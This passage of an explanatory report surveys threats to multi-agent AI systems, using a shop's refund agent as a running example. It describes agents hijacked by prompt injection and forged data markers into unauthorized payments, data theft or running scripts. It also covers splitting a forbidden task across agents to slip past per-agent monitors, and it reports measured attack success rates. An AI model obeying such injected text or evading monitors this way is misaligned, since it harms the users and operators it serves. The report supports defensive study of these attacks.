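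The playbook's contributors describe the higher numbers as "project-local" and ask anyone citing them to say that they don't come from OWASP. They also list twelve "blindspot" threats, numbered BV-1 to BV-12, that they think OWASP's original fifteen don't adequately cover. One is a malicious package that enters through an agent's software dependencies, a threat that OWASP's new T17 largely covers.

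The confusion may have started inside OWASP. In April 2025 it released the *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0*, which applies its threat list to systems of several agents. Elevate Consult, a consultancy, says the guide defines threats up to T25. If so, OWASP's own contributors were using T16 and T17 eight months before the revised taxonomy gave them their current meanings. A consultancy's summary is weak evidence for this, though, and checking the guide itself would confirm or refute it.

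Lower T-numbers are ambiguous too, because ATFAA, a separate taxonomy of nine agent threats by two Amazon Web Services engineers, also uses them. Poisoning of knowledge and memory is T3 in ATFAA but T1 in OWASP's list, and identity spoofing is T6 in ATFAA but T9 in OWASP's. MAESTRO's layer numbers have also changed meaning between versions. Layer 5 was evaluation and observability in 2025, but in the ten-layer version it belongs to the group for agency, environment and execution.

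Two readers could therefore take a bare "T17" in a threat model or a supplier's contract to mean different threats. Giving the threat's name, document and version is safer, as in "T17, supply chain compromise, OWASP taxonomy version 1.1". The shop should also keep the edition it used so that an auditor can check the reference.

### How much do the frameworks cover?

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026), Tam Nguyen and two colleagues tried to measure what sixteen frameworks miss by scoring each against 193 threats in nine categories. A framework got 1 point for minimal guidance on a threat, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance, and 3 for a direct and specific defence. Its coverage is the share of threats on which it scored at least 2.

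OWASP's agent-security initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3 per cent, or 126 threats. It scored a 3, meaning it offered a direct defence, on only 28 of them, and its guidance on the other 98 was moderate or indirect. OWASP would still lead if only direct defences counted, but with 14.5 per cent. ATLAS covered 52.8 per cent of the threats, and 9.8 percentage points of that came from direct defences.

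For OWASP, the researchers also treated five documents as one framework, including the Top 10 and a document on MAESTRO, so its figure is not a score for its list of seventeen threats. A US Defense Department toolkit for generative AI tied for second place with ATFAA and its accompanying defences. Both scored 62.2 per cent, six threats behind OWASP. Nguyen and his colleagues did the scoring themselves, and with such a small margin, other scorers could well have ranked the frameworks differently.

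The 193 threats also need some caution. The researchers had a generative AI model read a long technical description of multi-agent systems and propose threats, and one certified specialist did the initial review of the roughly 1,700 candidates. The researchers told the model to leave out risks already documented for single models, so general guides were likely to score badly. One of the sixteen dates from 2021, before agents built on language models were common.

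Averaged over all sixteen frameworks, the worst-covered categories were these:

| Category | Number of threats | Average score (1 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-determinism | 34 | 1.231 |
| Data leakage | 34 | 1.340 |
| Trust exploitation | 34 | 1.369 |

Non-determinism means that an agent can respond differently to the same input. The refund agent might reject a doctored invoice in nineteen tests and accept it in the twentieth, so a passed test is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software. The low score for data leakage is consistent with OWASP's own list, which has no T-number for it.

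No category averages as much as 1.6 across the sixteen frameworks. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that no framework covers a majority of any category, but the paper's own figures contradict it. OWASP averages 2.16 on the 19 threats to identity, which is possible only if at least 11 of them scored 2 or 3.

### Gaps in OWASP's multi-agent guide

A coverage score shows how much a framework leaves out but gives little information about what is missing. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, looked for specific gaps and proposed 17 additions. They judged that OWASP's guide covered seven of these in part and ten not at all.

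Many of the additions need no attacker. In reasoning collapse, one agent gives another a vague instruction, and the second tries actions that make no sense. In goal drift, a task changes slightly each time an agent passes it on. The shop's first agent might report that a customer who was charged twice wants two refunds, and the fraud checker would then look at the wrong claim. OWASP's guide includes manipulation of an agent's intent, but Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt point out that it leaves out unintentional drift.

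Other additions involve agents that each look harmless. An attacker can split a forbidden task between several agents so that none breaks its own rules, and a monitor that watches one agent at a time will miss it. A planning agent can also force through an action that a checking agent objected to, as would happen at the shop if the refund agent could overrule the fraud checker.

One of the additions is a threat that defences create. A filter that rewrites messages between agents to remove hidden instructions may also remove something the next agent needs. A filter at the shop might delete the sentence "the manager approved this" from a doctored invoice and also from a manager's genuine note, so the threat model has to include the filter as well as the agents.

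Some of Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt's "not covered" verdicts look too strict. One gap they identify is that the guide doesn't treat flawed tests and benchmarks as something that can be attacked. But MAESTRO, which many users of the guide rely on, already has an entry for attackers who manipulate evaluation results. Their case is stronger when nobody is attacking, as when agents learn to produce the keywords a test looks for without doing the task.

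Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt describe their field as anticipatory, meaning it includes threats that are possible in principle as well as those that have already occurred. Their additions can give a shop early warning, but the paper doesn't establish how often any of the 17 occurs, so an engineer couldn't use it to decide whether goal drift deserves attention before doctored invoices.

### Why a longer list isn't always better

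Adding these 17 threats to OWASP's 17 would double the list an engineer has to read. At half an hour per threat, OWASP's taxonomy would take about a day, and the 193 threats in the coverage study would take more than two working weeks. The shop might be safer if it spent most of that time on a refund limit.

The number of threats listed in each category can also distort a coverage score. Injection accounts for only 7 of the 193 threats in the study, or 3.6 per cent, although prompt injection is a common first step in attacks on agents. Non-determinism, data leakage and trust exploitation together account for 102, more than half. A framework that covered only injection, however well, would score below 4 per cent. Splitting injection into 34 threats and merging those on data leakage into seven would have changed the frameworks' scores, even with no change to their content.

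Some entries also add little. For five of the 193 threats, no framework scored more than 1 point. Three of these concern particular planning methods, which the shop may not use. Another is "other multi-agent trust exploitation risks", a catch-all category that nobody could address specifically.

In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) count at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk and argue that almost all of them name risks without showing how to test for them. They illustrate such testing with published results on leaks of personal data from an early version of GPT-4. The model never revealed an email address when simply asked, but it did so 51 per cent of the time after seeing one example of a model revealing an address, and 84 per cent of the time after seeing three. A single entry called "data leakage" would cover all three results, so a company could run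 only the first test and mark the risk as tested.

They then rate the severity of each result from 0 to 5, using different thresholds for different kinds of leak. A model gets the worst rating at 60 per cent for repeating data that a user has just typed in, but at 30 per cent for revealing personal data from its training, because the people concerned did not know they were exposed. The thresholds are a first attempt, and Eticas, which sells audits, keeps most of its others private. But even one worked example gives an engineer a test to run. The shop could do the same for the doctored invoice by writing twenty versions of it, sending them to a test copy of the refund agent, and counting how many refunds it pays.

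## What counts as goal manipulation, and how well do agents resist it?

The shop's twenty test invoices would show how often one attack succeeds against one agent. Researchers have run much larger tests of goal manipulation, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to achieve or how it plans to achieve it. The attacks' success rates range from zero to more than 80 per cent, partly because models differ and partly because testers gave attackers different amounts of knowledge and numbers of tries.

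### Where the category begins and ends

T6 covers attacks that alter an agent's planning, reasoning or evaluation of its own work. OWASP says attackers can do this through prompt injection, compromised data sources and malicious tools. ASI01, agent goal hijack, is very similar. The *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes attackers who manipulate an agent's natural-language input to change its goals, and so leak data, alter outputs or take over workflows. T6 is a little broader because it includes the endless self-analysis attack, which stalls an agent without giving it a new goal.

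Prompt injection is a technique that attackers can use for goal manipulation, among other purposes. The table uses the shop example to show how goal manipulation differs from related categories.

| Threat | What the attacker changes | At the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection with one bad output | A single reply | Hidden text makes the agent quote the wrong returns deadline, after which it handles the case normally |
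| Goal manipulation | The aim or the plan | Hidden text makes the agent search the customer's past orders and refund all of them |
| Tool misuse | How the agent uses a tool | The agent is settling a genuine complaint but pays $2,000 instead of $200, because an attacker altered the amount |
| Memory poisoning | What the agent remembers | The agent stores a false rule about opened goods and applies it to other customers next month |

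To tell them apart, an investigator can look at what the agent did after it read the attacker's text. If it kept choosing steps that served the attacker, its goal had changed. This check is less useful when the agent took only one step.

Some attacks leave the agent's goal unchanged and corrupt the information it relies on. *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes what researchers at Seoul National University, the University of Illinois and the company Largosoft call agent data injection. In one attack, a coding assistant looks for a fix from a project's maintainer and finds a comment with a forged author line. It then tries to run the attacker's command as part of the user's task.

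The shop's doctored invoice is close to this, because it falsely claims the manager's approval and paying approved refunds is the agent's job. If the invoice included an instruction to ignore the refund rules, it would be a clearer case of T6. The difference matters because a filter that looks for injected instructions might catch the second invoice and miss the first.

### How an outsider's aim gets into a plan

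A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text. When the refund agent opens an invoice, the invoice's text is therefore added to the shop's rules, the customer's message and the record of steps so far, and the model chooses its next step based on all of it.

Suppose the model mistakes a hidden sentence for part of its task and looks up the customer's old orders. The program adds the lookup and its results to the input. On the next turn, the input shows a search for old orders already under way, which makes refunding them look like the natural next step.

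Developers often put markers around data so that the model can recognise it. The data injection study found that models interpret these markers by guesswork, whereas an ordinary program follows strict rules. An attacker can add fake markers to a field they control, and the model may see an email or tool result that never existed. The fake markers often worked even when they used the wrong characters.

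OWASP describes three versions of the attack on planning:

- In gradual plan injection, the attacker adds small sub-goals one at a time, and the agent drifts from its purpose while each step still looks logical.
- In direct plan injection, the attacker tells the agent to drop its instructions and run a series of tools for them.
- In indirect plan injection, the instructions arrive in the output of a tool, and the agent takes them for part of its own task.

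"Gradual" describes an attack's pace, while "direct" and "indirect" describe its route, so a gradual attack can be either direct or indirect. For example, a customer makes a gradual, direct attack by persuading the refund agent over several messages to check old orders, then total them, then "correct" them. A check that looks at each message separately could easily pass them all.

It may be easier to stop an agent than to steer it. Tracebit, a security company, planted text in a simulated corporate network to trigger the safety training of AI agents attacking it. According to Help Net Security's *"Context bombs" can frustrate AI-driven attacks* (2026), Anthropic's Opus 4.8 gained full administrator access in 93 per cent of runs without the text and in none with it. Tracebit used the text defensively, but a rival could use similar text to shut down the shop's customer service. The result may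 not carry over to an agent handling refunds, because it depended on the agents doing something their developers had trained them to refuse.

### EchoLeak

Sotiropoulos and his co-writers illustrate ASI01 with the EchoLeak incident. An attacker emails instructions to someone who uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's messages and files to answer questions. Copilot reads the email along with other messages and files, and leaks data. Cycode, a security vendor, calls this zero-click theft, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click anything. The flaw is listed in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

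EchoLeak shows that the attack worked against a widely used product, but whether it changed the agent's goal is debatable, since the leak seems to have needed only one corrupted answer. Under a strict definition, it could count as ordinary prompt injection.

Criminals have also started to plant instructions on public web pages. Google found that the number of malicious instructions rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). Forcepoint, a security company, found one that contained all the details of a PayPal transaction and targeted agents that can make payments. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, so the attackers in the tests below are probably more skilled than most that the shop would face today.

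### Testing with tailored attacks

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes its first hijacking tests in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It ran them on AgentDojo, an open-source test bed from ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a Slack chat system and a bank. In each scenario, the agent is doing an ordinary task for a user when it comes across data containing an attack. CAISI counts a hijack if the agent completes the attacker's task. It tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models at resisting these attacks.

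The strongest ready-made attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used a sample of the office tasks to write attacks tailored to this model. The best one succeeded 81 per cent of the time on office tasks the team had set aside. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target company.

The model is now old, but the jump from 11 to 81 per cent still illustrates how a test that uses only published attacks can make an agent look much safer than it is. This can happen because developers have often trained their models against those attacks.

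CAISI also reported its results by attacker goal. Across five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average. Running a malicious script was both likely to succeed and very damaging, while large-scale file theft succeeded less often but would do far more harm than a stray email. The shop should similarly record how often attacks make the agent pay a refund separately from how often they make it send an odd reply.

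### A competition with 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition with 13 models and 41 scenarios. The agents used business tools in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a computer through its screen in 8. Competitors controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a web page. They could see the whole conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause, but they didn't have the full descriptions of the agent's tools. The agent then had one turn to act.

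The 464 competitors made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful attacks accumulated at a roughly constant rate, so the competitors did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

The success rates depend on what counts as an attempt, because competitors could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Across all models, 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8 per cent of the 67,634 submissions. The submission rate is biased upwards because people tended to submit attacks that looked promising. The attempt rate includes a lot of experimenting, which a real attacker would also do.

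Dziemian and colleagues describe the results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, because real attackers usually know less. But the figures aren't a safe upper bound for the shop. In most scenarios, the agent also had to hide the attack from its user in its final reply. A fraudster who writes to the refund agent doesn't need it to hide anything, because the fraudster is the one who reads the reply.

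CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models were also likely to beat the weaker ones, but not the reverse. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on a robust model and reuse it against a company that uses a cheaper one. CAISI also notes that more capable models were not uniformly more robust, so a company can't judge a model's resistance from its general ability.

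### What the developers report

AI companies publish injection results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's tests. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, attackers' success rates vary widely by use. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts rose to 78.6 per cent without extra safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

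By July, Anthropic was reporting much better figures for Claude Opus 5. The Decoder reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0 per cent of the time on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the competition, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. For browser agents, the rate was zero across 129 scenarios. That is a strong result, but if the scenarios were a random sample, a true rate of about 2 per cent would still produce no successful attacks one time in twenty.

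Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card's comparison with other companies' models. Attacks on Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 20.0 per cent of the time within 15 attempts. For two other versions, Terra and Luna, the rates within 15 attempts were 30.4 and 43.9 per cent.

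OpenAI's own tests rank the three versions in the opposite order. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded on average 3.77 per cent of the time against Sol, 3.32 per cent against Terra and 2.94 per cent against Luna. Direct attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, succeeded against Sol only about 0.05 per cent of the time. A company relying on OpenAI's figures would pick Luna, the version that did worst on Gray Swan's benchmark. Both companies have since released newer models.

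| Test | Agent's work | Attempts allowed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Simulated office tasks | 1 | 11% with ready-made attacks, 81% with tailored ones |
| CAISI, same model | Five harmful tasks | 1, then 25 | 57%, then 80% |
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | Business tools, coding, computer use | No fixed number (rate is per attempt) | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extra safeguards | Computer use | 1, then 200 | 17.8%, then 78.6% |
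| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's benchmark | 1, then 15 | 3.1%, then 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark | 15 | 2.0% |

### Why the number of attempts matters

A fraudster who fails with one invoice can send another. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For GPT-5.6 Sol, p is 0.031, so an attacker who makes 15 attempts should have about a 38 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

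The measured figure was 20 per cent, more than six times the rate for one attempt but only about half of what the formula predicts. The likely reason is that the attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If four in five scenarios were impossible to break and each attempt on the rest worked 15.5 per cent of the time, the average for one attempt would still be 3.1 per cent, but the rate within 15 attempts would be about 18 per cent, close to the measured figure.

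If the true pattern is anything like that, the average is a poor guide for the shop, because the shop's agent is either in the vulnerable fifth or outside it. If it is in that fifth, a fraudster who sends 100 invoices for $200 each can expect about 15 refunds, or roughly $3,000, unless someone notices.

The shop can learn more by testing its own agent. If each invoice had a 15.5 per cent chance of working, at least one of twenty would work about 97 per cent of the time. If the chance were 1 per cent, all twenty would fail about four times in five, so a clean result rules out only serious weaknesses.

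### Training and filtering

Training an agent's model on attacks that have worked can make the agent more resistant, but using more attacks doesn't necessarily help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm, who used two automated attack tools on the same small model, Qwen3-4B. One tool found 7,132 working attacks and the other found 4,282. The copy of the model retrained on the larger collection did worse. In the worst case, new attacks hijacked it on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy.

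Forty tasks is a small sample, and the researchers chose tasks they already knew to be vulnerable. But the larger collection also did worse in three of their four set-ups. They say this is because an attack tool keeps rewording a trick that works, so the model gets thousands of versions of a few attacks.

The PIPETTE method rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Afterwards, ready-made attacks succeeded less than half a per cent of the time on AgentDojo. Attackers who kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries still succeeded against up to 10 per cent of the 40 weak spots. The training did not make the agent too cautious, as it completed 64.95 per cent of tasks when there was no attack, up from 61.86 per cent before.

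Filters are simpler to add, but they can keep the agent from finishing its work. PromptGuard scans incoming text and discards any email or document it flags, including the parts the agent needs. Against one attack, it blocked slightly more attempts than PIPETTE did, but the agent finished only 16.19 per cent of its users' tasks.

These defences make the model less likely to obey an outsider, but their measured success lasts only until someone finds a new attack. Dziemian and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who adapted to a defence got past systems with a reported attack success rate of zero. Baek and colleagues found that few of the studies they reviewed had tested defences against attackers who adapt.

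### Separating instructions from data

Other designs assume the model will sometimes obey hidden text, and limit what that text can change. One model plans the task from trusted instructions before the system opens any outside document. A second model, which has no tools, reads the document and can only fill in values such as an order number. An ordinary program then carries out the plan, so hidden text may corrupt a value but can't add a step.

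CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, works this way. It also tracks where each value came from, so it can refuse, for example, to send private data to an address found in a stranger's email. On AgentDojo it completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent, but its security depends on the program's rules, which an attacker can't change by persuasion.

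In some of the lost tasks, the right steps depend on what a document says. If a customer writes "please do what my attached letter asks", the agent can't plan before it has read the letter. Such a design will block more useful work in jobs that need more freedom.

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which makes sense for a personal assistant. But the refund agent's user is a customer, who may be the fraudster. The plan would have to come from the shop's own rules, and the agent would have to treat the customer's message as data, like the invoice.

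Even then, the doctored invoice could succeed if the program let the reading model fill in whether a manager had approved it. The plan would run exactly as the shop intended and pay the fraudster. The program should look for the approval in the shop's own records, which customers can't edit.

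## What counts as a cascading error, and how far do errors spread?

A cascading error is a fault or false belief that grows as it spreads through later steps, memory or other agents. If the refund agent accepts one false approval, the shop loses one refund, but it may lose many if the agent also stores the approval as a rule or passes it to another agent as fact. OWASP's lists have two entries for cascading errors, T5 and ASI08, which cover different things.

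### False beliefs and spreading faults

T5, cascading hallucination attacks, covers the spread of hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements that a model generates. According to OWASP, a single agent can reinforce a hallucination through self-critique or memory, because it treats its own earlier output as evidence. Agents in a group can also repeat the hallucination to one another.

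For example, the refund agent might misread a courier's tracking page and note in its memory that the courier loses parcels. It might then believe the next customer who reports a missing parcel because of that note, and record another loss. After a month, the memory could contain dozens of reported losses that all depend on the first mistake.

Cascading Hallucination Attacks (T5) don't require an attacker, although all four of OWASP's scenarios have one. In one scenario, an attacker plants a false treatment guideline in a medical assistant, and later recommendations build on it. This is very close to memory poisoning (T1), which covers planting the falsehood, whereas T5 covers how it grows afterward.

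ASI08, cascading failures, covers any fault that spreads. According to *Cascading Failures*, a lesson from the security company Snyk, the fault could start as a hallucination, a poisoned memory, a malicious prompt or a corrupted tool response.

A cascading failure can happen without a false belief. If the shop's payment system slows down, the refund agent may repeat its requests, which may slow the system further until other services that depend on it stop too.

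T5 matters most for an agent that keeps lasting memory or reviews its own work, even if it works alone, while ASI08 matters most where agents trigger one another's actions without a person in between, even if none of them keeps any memory. The shop's design has both weaknesses.

Both entries differ from the single error that starts a cascade, which *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the seed. Language models have uneven abilities, so an agent that handles hard cases well can fail unexpectedly on an easy one. A human colleague might question a strange result, but the next agent typically accepts it. In an example from *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, one agent extracts the wrong user ID from a conversation, and the next assumes the ID is valid and looks up someone else's account. A simple check that the ID belongs to the customer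 would have stopped the error there.

### How small errors add up

Even rare errors become likely in a long task. If an agent gets each step of a 50-step task wrong 2 per cent of the time, the chance that it gets every step right is 0.98^50, or about 36 per cent. If a check catches and corrects 80 per cent of the errors, the error rate per step falls to 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004, and the chance of a perfect run rises to 0.996^50, or about 82 per cent.

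The calculation depends on three assumptions from a theorem about teams of agents in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026): errors are independent, a single surviving error spoils the result, and the checker catches the same share of errors throughout. The second assumption is often too strict, since a typo in an internal note won't cost the shop anything. The independence assumption can fail in two ways.

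A checker that shares the agent's model may misread an invoice just as the agent did. If it cannot detect half the errors and catches 80 per cent of the rest, it catches only 40 per cent overall. The chance of a perfect run is then about 55 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if it caught 80 per cent of all errors.

Errors can also come in clusters because the steps share a memory. Suppose nine runs in ten are perfect, but in the tenth a false memory entry causes ten wrong steps. The average error rate is still 2 per cent, but 90 per cent of runs are perfect instead of 36 per cent. But the bad runs are worse, and they are harder to spot because the wrong steps are consistent with one another. The shop therefore can't tell from an average error rate whether it has many small problems or a few large ones.

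### Failures in recorded runs

The best-known evidence on what goes wrong in teams of agents is MAST, a failure taxonomy that Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes it as sorting 1,642 recorded runs from seven frameworks into 14 kinds of failure, in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the share of failures in each group, based on an analysis of a little over 200 runs:

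- poor specification, such as vague instructions or roles: 41.77 per cent
- misalignment between agents, such as a bad handoff: 36.94 per cent
- failure to verify the work: 21.30 per cent

The first group mostly contains initial errors, while the other two include the handoffs and missing checks that let those errors spread. The shares don't show how many failures cascaded, because a vague instruction can ruin a task without misleading a second agent.

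*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as arguing that better models alone won't remove all these failures, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. That is plausible for failures caused by missing checks. But a stronger model should make fewer initial errors, so the proportions may well have changed since 2025.

### What happens to a planted error

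To trace how an error spreads, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one in teams of agents built with six popular frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's standing instructions. They then counted the agents that went on to rely on the notice, excluding those that mentioned it only to reject it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, including in teams where one agent was assigned to review the work.

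That result is close to a worst case, because agents have good reason to trust their standing instructions and an outsider usually can't change them. The researchers also sent false claims as ordinary messages. A plainly worded claim almost never corrupted the final result, except in one setting where it did 46.7 per cent of the time. When they presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it corrupted the result at least 76.7 per cent of the time in every framework except CrewAI. So agents discard some false claims, but they are much more likely to accept one that falsely appeals to authority, like the one in the shop's doctored invoice.

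Errors also take more work to correct the longer they go unaddressed. When Xie and colleagues intervened at the second step, one round of work already relied on the claim. By the sixth step, 3.9 rounds did. This increase is partly true by definition, but it means a late correction has to undo a set of conclusions that support one another.

Other researchers have tried to predict how errors spread without running the whole system each time. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, inserted errors into six kinds of agent workflow, using three Qwen models of different sizes. They gave the error either to every agent or to only one. They measured how much an error in each agent's input changed that agent's output, and combined these measurements along the workflow to predict the change in the final answer.

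The predictions ranked the test conditions by vulnerability in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. This is encouraging for companies that would rather test agents one at a time. But the tasks were question answering, and the method predicts how much an answer changes, not whether it is wrong.

Some errors shrink as they pass along a chain of agents, because a later agent can correct an earlier agent's mistake. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), which tests chains of two to seven agents, therefore measures recovery from errors as well as their growth. It also lists overcorrection as a type of failure, so a check can introduce errors too.

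### How the arrangement of agents changes the spread

In experiments by Xie and colleagues, a false notice spread one agent at a time when the agents were arranged in a chain. When a central agent directed the others, the notice reached all of them once the central agent accepted it. When all agents read one another's messages, it reached nearly all of them within three steps.

In teams with a central agent, how far an error spread depended on where it started. In the LangGraph framework, an error that began with the central agent reached the whole team, while one that began with a worker reached only 9.7 per cent of it. In CrewAI, the figures were 100 and 15.9 per cent. A coordinator can therefore contain other agents' mistakes, but its own spread unchecked, so it is the best place for a resource-intensive check.

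Xie and colleagues model the spread of errors as an epidemic. An agent adopts a claim from another agent's message with probability β and drops it at rate δ. How densely the agents are linked is measured by ρ, which equals k if each agent reads messages from k others. A claim initially spreads to more agents if βρ is greater than δ.

For teams in which everyone reads everyone's messages, the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025. At those values, even two agents that read each other's messages (ρ = 1) would be at almost fifteen times the threshold. In a strict one-way chain, ρ is 0 and the condition never holds, yet a claim can still pass from the first agent to the last. The formula detects beliefs that agents reinforce in one another, so a low value doesn't show that a simple pipeline is safe. The researchers call the formula a heuristic.

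In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared arrangements of agents on ordinary tasks, without planting errors. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task set, keeping the tools and prompts the same. The tasks included web research, financial analysis, planning and software repair.

| Arrangement | How it works | Extra reasoning turns | Error amplification | Tasks solved |
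|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | One agent does everything | None | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | Agents work separately and a final step joins their answers | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | Agents debate with one another | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and checks the work | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus some direct messages between agents | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

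The amplification column estimates the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. It does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often as one agent, which would be impossible because a single agent already failed on more than half the tasks. When Kim and colleagues compared failure rates directly, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Amplification also had no statistically significant effect on success once they accounted for other measures of coordination.

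The last column is a better guide. Independent agents did worst, probably because nobody checked their answers before the final step combined them. Their errors accumulated more than they cascaded, because the agents never read one another's work. Adding a coordinator brought the success rate back to about that of a single agent, but used nearly four times as many turns.

The effect varied widely between tasks. Central coordination improved results by 80.8 per cent on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but halved them on a planning task in which each step depends on the one before. Extra agents also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. Today's models are stronger than those in the study, so a single agent probably exceeds that level on more types of task.

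Discussion between agents can also introduce errors. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three cases in which agents had to settle on a probability. In a pipeline, later agents gave a confident answer without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. When agents criticised one another's views, pressure to agree silenced a minority that was right. When they sought consensus, they ended up near the midpoint. These are single cases, but they show why agreement between agents is weak evidence that they are correct.

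### Independent verification

A check is most useful when it relies on something the first agent didn't produce. So the shop's fraud checker should read the invoice and payment records itself, not only the refund agent's summary.

Xie and colleagues tested a filter that sits between agents and splits each message into separate claims. It blocks any claim that contradicts one it has already confirmed, and sends the message back for rewriting. The filter has three settings for claims it can't yet confirm or reject. The table compares its results with those of three other defences, averaged over three frameworks and several attacks.

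| Defence | Runs that avoided the planted error | Runs with a usable, correct result | Tokens per such result | Seconds per such result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 12,749 | 92 |
| AGrail, which checks whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 | 99 |
| A guard on which agent may act next | 76% | 16% | 13,323 | 65 |
| Filter, labelling uncertain claims | 89% | 88% | 21,227 | 150 |
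| Filter, verifying uncertain claims from central agents | 93% | 91% | 30,844 | 180 |
| Filter, verifying all uncertain claims | 94% | 93% | 57,610 | 218 |

Self-review used the fewest tokens but did poorly, working less than 1 per cent of the time against disguised claims in LangGraph. An agent is a poor judge of a claim it has already accepted. The strictest filter used 2.7 times as many tokens as the lightest but produced only five more usable results per hundred. The averages slightly overstate how well the filter works, because in LangGraph the lightest setting stopped only 58.3 per cent of claims that the researchers had disguised as policy.

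The filter checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves. The shop has records of orders and payments, but none for checking a customer's statement that a vase arrived broken.

Several agents can also do the same step and take a majority vote, an approach that *The Six Sigma Agent* builds on. If three agents each err independently 2 per cent of the time, at least two are wrong only about 0.12 per cent of the time, but the step costs three times as much. If all three read the same poisoned memory, the vote gives almost no protection.

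Strengthening only the weakest agent may take fewer resources than strengthening every agent. Yu and colleagues used their measurements to choose which agent should receive documents retrieved for the question. Compared with no retrieval, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points and token use rose by 16 per cent.

False alarms are another drawback, and they add up as errors do. A check that wrongly stops 2 per cent of correct steps would interrupt about 64 per cent of 50-step runs at least once.

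### Limits on spread

Since no check catches everything, designers can also limit how far an error spreads. OWASP recommends keeping memory separate between sessions, recording the source of each new entry, and letting only trusted sources write to long-term memory. For groups of agents, it suggests quotas and restrictions on which agents can communicate. Aikido, a security vendor, also recommends circuit breakers, which cut a connection after repeated failures.

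These limits are easy to run, but they also block useful information. If the refund agent forgets everything between sessions, a customer with a long-running complaint has to explain it again every time. A compromise would be to let the agent remember facts about a case, such as the order number and complaint date, but never general rules about refunds, which the shop's staff would write.

### Rollback

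Rollback returns a system to an earlier state that its operator believes is sound. OWASP recommends saving snapshots of memory and keeping a history of how each piece of knowledge changed. Without that history, a shop might delete a false refund rule but keep the conclusions its agent drew from it.

Rollback was essential to the filter that Xie and colleagues tested. With detection running but blocking and rollback switched off, only 3.1 per cent of runs avoided the planted error, compared with 2.2 per cent with no defence. Those runs also used almost five times as many tokens as undefended ones.

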